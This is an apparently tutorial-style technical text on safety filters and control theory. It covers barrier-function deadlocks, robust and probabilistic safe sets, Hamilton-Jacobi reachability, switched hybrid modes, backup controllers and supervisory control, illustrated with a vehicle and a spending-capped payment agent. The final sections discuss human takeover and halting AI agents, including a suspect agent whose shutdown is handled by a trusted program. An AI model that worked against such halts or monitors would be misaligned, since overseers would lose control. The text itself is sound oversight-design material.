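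A robot moves on a plane, and its action is its velocity. The goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle lies directly between the robot and the goal. The controller commands motion straight towards the goal, and the filter removes the component that would take the robot into the obstacle. At the obstacle's edge, that component is the entire command, so the robot stops. This point is a new equilibrium, where the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

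If V is half the squared distance to the goal, a slight sideways offset solves the problem. Part of the command then points along the edge, and the robot slides around. But Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that the stopping point can also attract nearby trajectories. They use

V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2

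and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The robot can get stuck at (0, 4.5), on the far side from the goal, where V is about 10.1. If it moves 30 degrees around the edge in either direction, V rises to about 10.9, because this function penalizes sideways displacement heavily. The controller therefore drives it back. In their simulation, even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reaches the goal.

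Their test compares the curvature of V with that of the obstacle. At the stopping point, the gradients of V and h are parallel, with ∇V = 3∇h. Along the edge, the second derivative of V is 6 and that of h is 1. Since 6 − 3 × 1 is positive, the point attracts the robot. With ordinary distance, the second derivative of V is 1, and 1 − 3 × 1 is negative, so the robot slides away after any sideways nudge.

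Reis and colleagues propose a modified program that rotates V as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the gradients do not line up. They prove that this eliminates equilibria on the edge. Their simulated trajectories all reach the goal, but the theorem does not guarantee arrival from every starting state. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria for a broader class of systems and offers another modified program.

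Undesired equilibria can remain even if the designer builds a good controller first and adds the filter afterwards. Mestres and colleagues find that, in this arrangement, they occur only on the boundary of the safe set. Their location does not depend on which h or α the designer chose to describe that set, so retuning α cannot remove them. The filter can also produce endless cycles or trajectories that run off to infinity, though Mestres and colleagues give conditions that rule these out. For some non-convex obstacles in the plane, they find stopping points that attract nearby trajectories whatever stabilizing controller the designer starts with.

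An obstacle can prevent any continuous feedback rule from guiding a system to a target from every starting position. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. At some position the dog has to switch abruptly from going left to going right. This is because the region of attraction of an asymptotically stable equilibrium must have the same topology as Euclidean space, which has no holes, and an obstacle makes a hole. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) proves a similar impossibility for a robot among any number of obstacles in the plane, if its feedback is continuous and does not depend on time.

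Designers can avoid this problem by giving up one of these assumptions. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) combines continuous control with discrete switches, although switching can itself cause instability. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) uses random noise to push the system off the undesired points. The problem is less settled for learned controllers. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists deadlock under hard barrier filters among the open problems.

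The topological argument does not apply to a payment agent, because it acts in discrete steps, but the agent can still stall. If it has $300 left under its cap and a $500 invoice to pay, it can propose the same payment indefinitely while the gate rejects it each time. The agent stays under its cap, but the invoice stays unpaid until someone changes the task or the limit.

### Harm that can be undone and harm that cannot

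Asymptotic stability of the safe set suits an agent whose harm can be undone. Suppose an agent manages a shared folder with a quota of 100 GB and can delete its own temporary files. At 120 GB, the violation is V = 20. If the agent must halve V at every step, the excess falls to 10 GB, then 5, then 2.5. If the harm is proportional to the size of the excess and to how long it lasts, the total harm is also limited, because the excess adds up to 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 GB-steps. An operator might reasonably accept this to avoid blocking a legitimate job that briefly needs extra space.

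Forward invariance suits an agent whose harm is permanent. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the stranger still has the file after the agent returns to acceptable behaviour. For such an agent, V must never rise above zero, and a check has to enforce this before the action runs.

Stability can still help prevent permanent harm if the designer places the safe set well inside the constraint set, as in the vehicle's 80 m rule. Leaving the inner set then does no permanent harm, provided that some action leads back. The vehicle can return by braking, but the payment agent has no comparable action, because its total never falls unless a recipient returns the money. An inner limit of $9,000 would give its operator an earlier warning, but the agent could not bring its total back below that limit.

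## Worst-case disturbances and the largest safe set

The safe set d ≥ v²/10 assumes that the vehicle can always slow down at 5 m/s². Suppose the road may slope downhill, which takes away up to 1 m/s² of that. The model becomes

ḋ = −v, v̇ = u + w, with −5 ≤ u ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1,

where w is the disturbance. The designer can now count on only 4 m/s², so the vehicle needs v²/8 metres to stop. At 20 m/s, this raises the required distance from 40 m to 50 m.

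A set is *robustly forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it for every disturbance signal within the stated range. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty*, extend the barrier condition in the same way: at each state, one action has to satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h) for every w in the range. For the vehicle, take h = d − v²/8 and α(h) = h. The worst case is w = 1, and the filter's limit becomes

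u ≤ 4(h/v − 1) − 1.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, this requires braking at 3 m/s². The earlier filter, which ignored slopes, let the vehicle hold its speed at that point.

Checking every w takes more work when there are several disturbances. If ḣ is linear in w and each disturbance has its own lower and upper limit, only the combinations of these limits need checking, but ten disturbances have 1,024 combinations. Abate and colleagues avoid this growth by splitting the equations of motion into increasing and decreasing parts. Their filter needs one inequality for each face of the safe set, however many disturbances there are.

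### Who moves last

The robust condition describes a game in which the controller picks u to make the margin to failure as large as possible, and an imaginary adversary picks w to make it as small as possible. The actual source of the disturbance may have no intentions, as with a hillside. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the adversary represents the fact that, whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst.

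The answer can depend on who moves last. In

max over u of min over w,

the adversary chooses after seeing the action. If the two operations change places, the controller chooses after seeing the disturbance, and the result can only be the same or better for the controller. For the vehicle it is the same, because u and w enter the equation as separate terms. Full braking is the best action on any slope, and the steepest slope is the worst for any action. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) relies on this kind of separation to ensure that the game has a single well-defined value.

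*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives an example that lacks that separation. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s and must stay out of a circle of radius 0.25 m. Twenty times a second, the controller commands a turning rate of up to 1.25 radians per second, and the disturbance may reverse the sign of the command. Suppose the car is heading straight for the centre of the circle. If the controller knew about each reversal in advance, it could compensate, and the car could still avoid the circle by starting to turn about 0.7 m from the centre.

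If the adversary moves last, the first command still helps, because a turn in either direction leads away from the centre. But the adversary can use any later command to turn the car back. The controller's best plan is therefore to turn once, by 0.0625 radians, and then drive straight. This misses the circle only if the car starts at least about 4 m from the centre, about six times as far.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, compare several rules about what each player knows. If both players had to fix their plans in advance, the game would not describe a controller that uses feedback. If the adversary knew all future actions, it would be unrealistically strong. They settle on *non-anticipative strategies*, in which the adversary's choice may depend on the controller's past and present actions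 but not on future ones. They acknowledge that this gives the adversary a slight advantage, but accept it because any resulting error makes the unsafe set too large, which is safer than making it too small. Notes by the CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, also describe the effect as small, although it is not small in the steering example.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that treating an unknown constant as a disturbance is also pessimistic, because the adversary may then change it at any moment. If the car's steering had been wired backwards, the controller could detect this after one command and correct for it. In the game, however, the adversary could rewire the steering twenty times a second.

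### Removing states step by step

When an adversary chooses the disturbances, the largest safe set, or viability kernel, contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system acceptable against every disturbance in the range. Specialists call this version the discriminating kernel.

A designer can compute the largest safe set by elimination. The designer starts with the constraint set and removes every state from which the adversary can force the system out of the set in one step, whatever action the controller takes. Some of the remaining states passed this test only because they led to states that are now gone, so the designer repeats the test on the smaller set until a round removes nothing.

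Every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the remaining set under every disturbance, so the remaining set is safe. It is also the largest safe set, because every state in any other safe set has an action that keeps the system in that set, so no round removes any of its states. If the number of states is finite, the procedure must end.

For the vehicle, each step lasts one second. At 20 m/s, one second of full braking on a level road takes 17.5 m, so the first round removes all shorter distances. The vehicle is then moving at 15 m/s and needs another 12.5 m for the next second, so the second round removes all distances under 30 m. The table gives the shortest distance that remains after each round at 20 m/s.

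| Round | Level road (m) | Slope of up to 1 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 42 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 |

Elimination can also remove every state. Suppose a service that the payment agent cannot cancel may charge up to $100 a month against the $10,000 cap. The first round removes totals above $9,900, the second removes totals above $9,800, and after 101 rounds no total is left. The largest safe set is empty because the adversary can charge every month forever. The set left after k rounds still contains exactly the totals from which the agent is guaranteed to be able to keep the cap for k months. For example, an agent that has spent $5,000 can stay within the cap for 50 months. If the contract limits the number of charges, the designer can add the number remaining, n, to the state. The safe set then consists of the states where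 s + 100n ≤ 10,000, with s the total spent so far.

### The safety value function

Elimination shows whether a state is safe but not by how much. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest future margin to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance. Let g(x) be the margin at this moment, which for the vehicle is the distance d. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the recursion as

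V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(F(x, u, w)) }.

The outer minimum is needed because the worst moment may be now or later. The largest safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0.

For the vehicle, V = d − v²/8. At 60 m and 20 m/s, V is 60 − 50 = 10 m. After one second of full braking on the steepest slope, the vehicle is 42 m away at 16 m/s, and V is again 42 − 32 = 10 m. The smaller of the current distance, 60 m, and the next value of V, 10 m, is 10 m, so the recursion holds. At 45 m and 20 m/s, V is −5 m, and the adversary can force a collision even though the vehicle could have stopped on a level road.

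To compute V, the designer starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k passes, the states with V ≥ 0 are those that remain after k rounds of elimination. The starting point matters because the equation has false solutions. For example, if the margin never falls below −50, setting V = −100 at every state satisfies the equation but classifies every state as unsafe.

Learning algorithms usually start from an arbitrary guess, so they need an equation with only one solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to mix in some of the present margin with a discount factor λ slightly below 1:

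V(x) = (1 − λ)g(x) + λ min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next) }.

This can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a state has a margin of 10, but the margin inevitably falls to −1 at the next step and stays there. With λ = 0.9, the state's value is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is positive even though failure is one step away. With λ = 0.99, the value is −0.89.

Oh and colleagues prove that the value function V is itself a valid discrete barrier function on the largest safe set, so a designer who can compute V does not have to search for a barrier function h. By the recursion, V(x) is no larger than the value that the best action guarantees at the next step. So from any safe state, some action keeps V from falling, which is more than the barrier condition requires. A filter built from V covers every state that any filter could keep safe.

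### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Let the game end at time 0 and start at an earlier time t < 0, and let V(x, t) be the smallest margin between t and 0. Mitchell and colleagues show how to find it from

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

The term ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, so the max-min expression is the best rate the controller can guarantee. If that rate is negative, V falls as the game gets longer. If it is positive, the minimum replaces it with zero and V stays the same.

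Without that minimum, the equation would measure only the margin at the final moment, and a vehicle that had driven all the way through an obstacle could count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues' proof lets the adversary freeze the system at any time, so a trajectory that has entered the obstacle cannot escape before the game ends.

For a long enough game, V typically stops changing inside the safe set, and the max-min rate there is never negative. For the vehicle, V = d − v²/8 gives

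−v − (v/4)(−5 + 1) = 0

under full braking and the steepest slope, as it should.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2005 version of the theorem connecting V to the safe set omits the condition that, for each state and action, the velocities the adversary can produce form a convex set. In the paper's counterexample, the system moves steadily forward towards a single forbidden point while the adversary must always push it left or right at full strength. To hit the point, the adversary's pushes would have to cancel exactly, but the controller can wait until they have moved the system slightly to one side and then push the same way. The system therefore always misses, though possibly by very little. Yet V is zero at the start, which by the old theorem means that the adversary wins. The error affects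 only states where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues do not think it should worry practitioners.

Numerical error is a more practical concern. Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, whose exact solution is known. At about 240,000 points on the boundary, the average error was less than 3 per cent of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. They also applied the method to about 1,600 cases from air traffic control in northern California and Nevada, where it detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. However, the error can have either sign, so the computed set may include unsafe states. For their inverted pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues left a buffer by requiring V ≥ 0.02 instead of V ≥ 0.

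### The cost of the grid

These programs store V at the points of a grid that covers the state space. Wabersich and colleagues used 101 × 201 points for the pendulum's two variables, and the calculation took about a minute on a laptop. Each further variable multiplies the number of points, so with 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per point, the memory grows as follows.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
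|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes |

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables, and slowly with four or five. Each additional variable requires a hundred times as much memory, so better hardware helps only a little. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives this growth in memory as the reason the classical method works only for systems with few variables.

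Some systems have a structure that reduces the computation needed. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits a system into smaller ones that may share variables. The method made exact calculations possible for drone models with six and ten variables. When an exact split is impossible, the designer can treat a variable from another part of the system as a disturbance. The resulting safe set is valid but smaller than necessary.

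If the planner is fixed and there is no disturbance, there is no game to solve. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) compute V at a state for robot motion policies of this kind by simulating one trajectory and recording its smallest margin. The policies converge to a goal, so the simulation can stop once the robot is in a small region around the goal that contains no obstacle. For large systems with disturbances, many researchers train a neural network to approximate V, but the approximation needs a separate proof before anyone can rely on it.

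### Bounding the violation

A designer may prefer to leave the disturbance out of the filter and ask how much harm it can do. Take the cautious barrier function h = d − v²/5 and a vehicle that never exceeds 7.5 m/s. A slope of 1 m/s² then lowers ḣ by at most 2v/5, or 3 m/s. The filter enforces ḣ ≥ −h for a level road, so on the real road

ḣ ≥ −h − 3.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −3, so h can fall no further. This is the limit k/c on the effect of a persistent disturbance, with k = 3 and c = 1. A vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore never goes more than 3 m outside it. Engineers call this kind of guarantee *input-to-state safety*, meaning that the system may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses a related property called integral disturbance-to-state safety.

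With α(h) = 5h, the bound shrinks to 0.6 m. The designer can also subtract 3 m from the original h, so that even the largest violation leaves d ≥ v²/5 and the vehicle does not touch the obstacle.

The bound requires braking power in reserve. With h = d − v²/5, h still rises at 0.6v under full braking on the steepest slope. With h = d − v²/10, which describes the largest safe set on a level road, h falls at 0.2v under the same conditions. A vehicle that starts braking on that slope 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s hits it at about 9 m/s, so the softer guarantee does not apply to the largest safe set.

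### Noise without a bound

Many standard noise models have no worst case. Gaussian noise, for example, can take any value, although large values are very rare. If the adversary could pick any value, the first round of elimination would typically remove every state, so the designer has to work with probabilities.

Small risks accumulate over many steps. If the system has a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set at each step, the probability that it is still inside after 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. If the chance of leaving at each step stays above some fixed positive number, the system will almost surely leave eventually, so no one can guarantee that it stays inside for all time.

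A guarantee for a limited number of steps is still possible. If the chance of an exit at each step is at most p, whatever happened before, the total risk over N steps is at most Np, even if the steps are not independent. For example, if p is 1 in 100,000, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%.

A designer can get such a bound by choosing a range for the noise and using the robust proof while the noise stays within it. Suppose the loss of braking changes randomly every second and is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25 m/s². A loss of more than 1 m/s² is four standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 0.003%. The 50 m rule therefore fails with a probability of at most 3.2% over 1,000 seconds. If the designer widens the range to 1.25 m/s², the vehicle needs 53.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the bound falls to about 0.03%.

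That is a large gain for 3.3 m, but it depends on the far tail of the distribution. Under this model, a loss of more than 1.25 m/s² happens about once in 3.5 million seconds, so a million seconds of driving data would probably contain none. For tool-using agents, researchers usually don't even have a formula for the tail, and they estimate the risk from logs.

### Disturbances outside the stated range

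Oh and colleagues describe the disturbance range and the model together as the operating conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. Outside them, the guarantee from robust invariance does not apply. Suppose the slope reduces the vehicle's braking deceleration by 2 m/s² instead of 1. A vehicle that starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, exactly on the edge of its robust safe set, hits it at 10 m/s despite full braking. From 70 m it would have stopped in time, because it needs 66.7 m. A larger V therefore gives some protection outside the operating conditions, but the proof does not show how large a departure from those conditions a given V can absorb.

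Input-to-state safety degrades more gradually. If the disturbance lowers ḣ by 6 m/s instead of 3, the bound on the violation doubles to 6 m, as long as the brakes still have enough power in reserve. The probabilistic bound is the most fragile against a deliberate opponent. It assumes bad outcomes are rare, but an attacker who can choose the outcome will choose a bad one at the first step, which reduces the chance of surviving 1,000 steps from 37% to zero.

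A wider range of disturbances covers more attacks and failures, but it can make the system useless. If the disturbance could cancel all 5 m/s² of braking, a vehicle would be safe only when parked. Seo and Bajcsy therefore use data to choose a range that excludes implausible outcomes, for a robot whose model of the world is learned from camera images. In their tests with a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

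## Switching to a backup controller or a halt

The proofs so far assume that the same equations govern the system at all times. Human gates break that assumption. While an approval request is pending, the planner's proposals have no effect, and after a takeover a person chooses the actions. Control theorists model such a system as a *hybrid system*. Its state is a pair (q, x), where x is the ordinary state and q is the *mode*, which sets the equations that apply.

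A gated system needs at least four modes:

| Mode | Source of the action | Vehicle | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | planner, through the safety filter | drives under the filter | pays within the cap |
| Waiting | none until a human answers | holds its speed | sends nothing |
| Human control | a person | the person drives | the person makes payments |
| Halted | a fixed stopping routine | brakes fully, then stays parked | sends nothing |

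Within a mode, x evolves as before. A *jump* changes the mode and may also change x, for example when a restart clears a counter.

### A safe set for each mode

To prove a hybrid system safe, the designer gives each mode q its own safe set S_q inside the constraint set and checks two conditions:

1. While the mode is q, every trajectory that starts in S_q stays in S_q.
2. Whenever a jump from q to another mode r is possible at a state in S_q, the state just after the jump is in S_r.

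The proof is by induction on the number of jumps. The state starts in the safe set of the first mode, and condition 1 keeps it there until the first jump. Condition 2 then puts it in the safe set of the next mode. The same argument applies to each later jump, so after any finite number of jumps, the state is in the safe set of the current mode.

The rule is easiest to apply when a single set S is invariant under every mode and jumps leave x unchanged. Condition 2 then holds because a state in S before a jump is still in S after it, so S stays invariant under any switching, whoever causes it. The payment cap is such a set if the spending check comes after the takeover point and no charge is pending. In that case, no sequence of approvals, takeovers and halts can push spending over the cap.

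A jump that changes the state x needs separate verification. Suppose a check enforces a $10,000 spending limit by reading a counter c. The agent has spent s = $9,000 when someone halts and restarts it, and the restart resets c to zero. The check will now allow another $10,000. The safe set should have been s ≤ c ≤ 10,000, and the restart puts the state outside it because s is now greater than c.

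The vehicle's modes have different safe sets. Suppose a person drives without the filter and can be relied on to brake at 2.5 m/s², but no harder. The safe set is then d ≥ v²/5 for human control and d ≥ v²/10 for the autonomous mode. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the autonomous vehicle is safe, but a handover to the person violates condition 2 because the person needs 80 m. A jump from human to autonomous control is always allowed.

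If only the system can start a handover, it can wait until the vehicle is in the smaller set. If the person can take over at any moment, condition 2 has to hold at every state in the autonomous set. The designer then has to shrink that set to d ≥ v²/5 or keep the filter between the person and the brakes. The smaller set restricts normal driving even if nobody takes over, and any delay before the person brakes shrinks it further.

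### Stable modes with an unstable combination

Stability has no comparable rule. A standard example from the 1990s, by the control theorist Michael Branicky, switches between two linear systems, ẋ = Ax and ẋ = Bx, with

A = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and B = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both matrices have eigenvalues −0.1 ± i√10, so under either one alone the state spirals into the origin. Under A it follows a slowly shrinking ellipse that is tall and narrow, 10x₁² + x₂² = constant. Under B the ellipse is wide and flat, x₁² + 10x₂² = constant. Both spirals run clockwise.

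Now start at (0, 1) and use B whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and A whenever their signs differ. B carries the state along a flat ellipse to the horizontal axis. Without damping it would arrive at a distance of √10, or about 3.16, and damping reduces this to 3.01. A then carries it along a tall ellipse to the vertical axis and multiplies the distance by 3.01 again. Over half a turn, which takes about one second, the distance grows by a factor of

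10e^(−0.1π/√10) ≈ 9.05.

After five half turns, the state is about 60,000 times as far from the origin as at the start. If the quadrants had been assigned the other way round, the state would have converged much faster than under either system alone.

Each system has a Lyapunov function, V_A = 10x₁² + x₂² for A and V_B = x₁² + 10x₂² for B, but V_B can rise while A is active. This is consistent with the invariance rule, because the sublevel sets of V_A are invariant under A and those of V_B are invariant under B. The only bounded, nonempty set that is invariant under both is the origin. Any other such set would have to contain the whole switched trajectory from one of its nonzero points, and that trajectory grows without limit. So separate stability proofs for a planner and its backup do not show that switching between them is safe.

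One remedy is to require a minimum time in each mode, called the *dwell time*. At any state, V_A and V_B differ by at most a factor of ten, so a switch can raise the active mode's function to at most ten times the previous mode's value. During τ seconds in a mode, that mode's function is multiplied by e^(−0.2τ). The decrease therefore outweighs the increase, and the state converges, if every stay lasts longer than ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 seconds, compared with the half second between switches under the quadrant rule.

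A long dwell time is dangerous for a safety switch because the monitor may have to take control back from the planner immediately after returning it. A better design lets the system switch to the backup controller at any time but requires it to stay there for a minimum period.

This also prevents *Zeno behaviour*, in which a model makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. For example, if a ball keeps half its speed at each bounce, its flights might last 2 seconds, then 1, then ½ and so on, and it would complete infinitely many bounces within 4 seconds. The induction covers only finitely many jumps, so it proves nothing about the state at 4 seconds or later. A real computer cannot switch infinitely often, but it can switch back and forth between two modes as fast as its clock allows. If every stay with the backup controller lasts at least one second, there can be only about 120 jumps a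 minute, because each stay involves one jump in and one jump out.

### Switches chosen by a language model

*Large Language Models in the Loop* describes a language model that supervises a fast controller as part of a switched system. The model resets targets, limits or modes every few seconds or minutes, and each choice holds until the next call. Successive choices are at least one inference time apart, which creates a dwell time, but it may be too short to ensure stability. If a model changed the mode of Branicky's system every 2.5 seconds, an unlucky sequence of choices could multiply the state's distance from the origin by about 2.5 at each switch.

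The survey offers a design template for a stability argument, not a theorem. If the fast loop tolerates bounded disturbances and the model's errors are bounded with a known probability, the state should stay within a bound that grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. The survey also concludes that stability across mode switches triggered by language models remains largely unanalyzed.

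Modes fit the template badly because the argument assumes that a small error in the model's output causes a small error in the control action. That is reasonable for a target speed that is wrong by 1 m/s, but confusing "autonomous" with "halted" is never a small error. The invariance rule avoids this difficulty because it applies regardless of why the model chose a mode, as long as a separate check enforces condition 2 before each jump.

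In the survey's model, the previous setting stays in force if a call times out. This is usually harmless when the call sets a target speed, but if a halt depends on the call, a timeout leaves the agent running.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s so that engineers could run complex control software without verifying it. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches control between them. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example, because its secondary flight controller relied on the control laws of the older 747.

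The designer first finds a safe set for the simple controller, a set of states from which that controller can keep the system acceptable by itself. At each check, the monitor predicts where the system will be at the next check if the complex controller stays in charge. If the predicted state is outside the safe set, the simple controller takes over immediately, while the current state is still inside it.

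For the vehicle, let the simple controller be full braking and the time between checks one second. If the planner proposes to hold 20 m/s, the monitor allows it at 60 m or more, because after one second the vehicle will still have at least the 40 m it needs to stop. If the planner proposes full acceleration, the vehicle will travel 21 m and reach 22 m/s, so the monitor requires 69.4 m. A monitor that does not receive the proposal in advance must always require 69.4 m. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which could be a language model, but it depends on the monitor, the sensors, the brakes and the model of the vehicle. The ride is rougher than with a barrier-function filter, because the monitor can only choose between the planner's action and full braking.

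Finding the simple controller's safe set is difficult when the system has many variables. *Backup barrier functions* extend the construction of h from an evasive manoeuvre. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state, so nobody has to compute the set in advance. The method in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) uses a backup controller, a small *backup set* that the system never leaves under that controller, and a horizon T, typically a few seconds. A state passes if the simulated system stays acceptable for T seconds and ends in the backup set.

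A few seconds of simulation can prove safety for all time. Suppose a state passes the test and the backup controller then runs for one second. The remaining T − 1 seconds of the original prediction are still acceptable and end in the backup set, where the system can stay for another second, so the new state also passes. Repeating this argument shows that the set of passing states is invariant under the backup controller, which makes it a safe set.

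The argument would fail without the backup set. If a vehicle starts 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, then after one simulated second of full braking it has not collided, but it is 12.5 m away, still moving at 15 m/s, and will crash. If the backup set contains only parked states, the test rejects this starting state.

Singletary writes that the size of the backup set does not affect the size of the resulting safe set, but the performance of the backup controller is critical. This is true only if the horizon T is long enough. With T = 4 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s fails the test even with a kilometre of clear road ahead, because it needs 5 seconds to stop.

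The filter then enforces the barrier condition along the whole simulated trajectory. Checking every moment would require infinitely many inequalities, so the filter checks a finite number of moments and adds a buffer to cover the gaps. If the vehicle moves at up to 20 m/s and the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a check. The vehicle can travel at most 1 m in that time, so a 1 m buffer is enough.

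Singletary tested the method in a simulation of a six-joint industrial robot arm with a person walking nearby. The model has 13 state variables, far too many for a grid. The backup controller moves two joints to draw the arm into a narrow vertical region around its base, which would be closed to people in a real factory. The person can walk in any direction at up to a maximum speed, so the region they could reach grows while the arm retreats, and the filter has to keep the arm out of that region throughout. When a user steered the simulated person towards the arm, the filter let the arm continue its task until the margin was almost zero, then kept the margin just above zero.

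Robots operating near each other also need compatible backup plans, since one robot's retreat may block another's. In one of Singletary's experiments, each of two robots chose among three backup strategies and broadcast its current choice.

### When the prediction is wrong

A backup controller also helps when a filter's quadratic program has no solution. In *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) explain that without disturbances, the program has a solution at any state that passes the safety check, if the backup controller respects the actuator limits. In their version for systems with disturbances, the program may have no solution. The backup controller then takes over until there is one again, and the safety guarantee still holds.

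Disturbances matter here because they make the simulated trajectory drift away from the real one. The filter could allow for the worst disturbance at every moment, but this is often too cautious. van Wijk and colleagues instead estimate the disturbance by comparing the system's predicted and actual motion. Let δ be the largest possible disturbance, r the fastest rate at which it can change, and λ the gain of the estimator. The estimation error after t seconds is at most

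δe^(−λt) + (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

This bound falls from δ towards r/λ, so the estimate helps if λ > r/δ. As the estimate improves, the filter can use a smaller buffer. The limit on r matters because an adversary that could change the disturbance abruptly would make the estimate useless.

The method was tested on a simulated object with a position limit and an acceleration between −1 and 1. The planner pushed the object towards the limit throughout. The object stayed within the limit despite an unknown disturbance of up to 0.08, and it could move faster than under a filter that always assumed the worst case.

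The backup set in this example does not quite satisfy the theorem, though, because it is not robustly invariant. It contains all states in which the object is within the limit and not moving towards it. The disturbance acts directly on the position as well as on the speed, so an object at rest exactly at the limit can drift across it, by less than 0.004 units, before the backup controller pulls it away. Requiring the object to be moving away at 0.08 or more would fix this.

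### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control* in the 1980s for systems that change only through discrete events. A supervisor watches the sequence of events and can disable some of them, called *controllable* events. The others are *uncontrollable*. For example, a supervisor can stop a payment agent from submitting a payment, but it can't stop the bank from settling a payment already submitted.

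Let K be the set of event sequences that the designer wants to allow, with every initial part of an allowed sequence also in K. A supervisor can enforce exactly K only if

s ∈ K, σ uncontrollable and sσ possible together imply sσ ∈ K.

Here sσ is the sequence s followed by the event σ. The condition means that an uncontrollable event can never turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. This is robust controlled invariance for discrete events, with the uncontrollable events as disturbances.

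Suppose no money may reach an unverified account. Submitting a payment to such an account does not break this rule, but the payment may then settle. The supervisor cannot disable settlement, so it has to disable the submission. Ramadge and Wonham showed that when K fails the condition, K always has a largest subset that satisfies it, and this subset gives the least restrictive supervisor. For finite systems, a computer can find the subset by repeated elimination, much as it finds the largest safe set.

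A right to cancel a payment does not necessarily help. In the basic theory, supervisors can prevent events but cannot force them, so the payment may settle before it is cancelled. If the bank guarantees to hold every payment for 30 minutes, a supervisor that can reliably issue a cancellation within that time may safely allow the submission.

A supervisor could satisfy any spending rule by disabling every payment, so the theory also requires that it always remain possible to complete the task, a property called *nonblocking*. The agent with $300 left under its cap and a $500 invoice to pay fails this requirement. A human pressing the stop button is an uncontrollable event, meaning the supervisor cannot prevent it, so a halt must be safe in every state the supervisor allows.

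### When a halt is safe

In the hybrid model, the halted mode has its own safe set, which contains the states from which the stopping routine keeps the system's behavior acceptable. People can safely halt an agent at any time only if every state in the autonomous mode's safe set is also in the halted mode's safe set. Baheri and Wei's assumption that HALT always leads to a safe state therefore has to be checked for each application.

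Whether a halt is safe depends on what the halt routine does. If it cuts power to the motor and the brakes, the vehicle does not stop. If it applies full braking, the vehicle avoids a collision from any state with d ≥ v²/10. Even then, the vehicle might stop on a railway crossing, which counts as safe only if the designer left crossings out of the constraint set. Other systems need different routines, such as landing for a flying drone or retreating for Singletary's robot arm.

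Halting a software agent can also prevent it from taking actions that would have kept it safe. Suppose a payment agent with a $10,000 cap has spent $7,500 and set up a standing order for $300 a month. While it runs, it can cancel the order before the total exceeds the cap. If someone stops its process and does nothing else, the ninth monthly charge takes the total to $10,200. A safe stopping routine would first cancel the order and any queued payments. If the agent itself is suspect, a small trusted program should do this, not the agent or a learned recovery policy.

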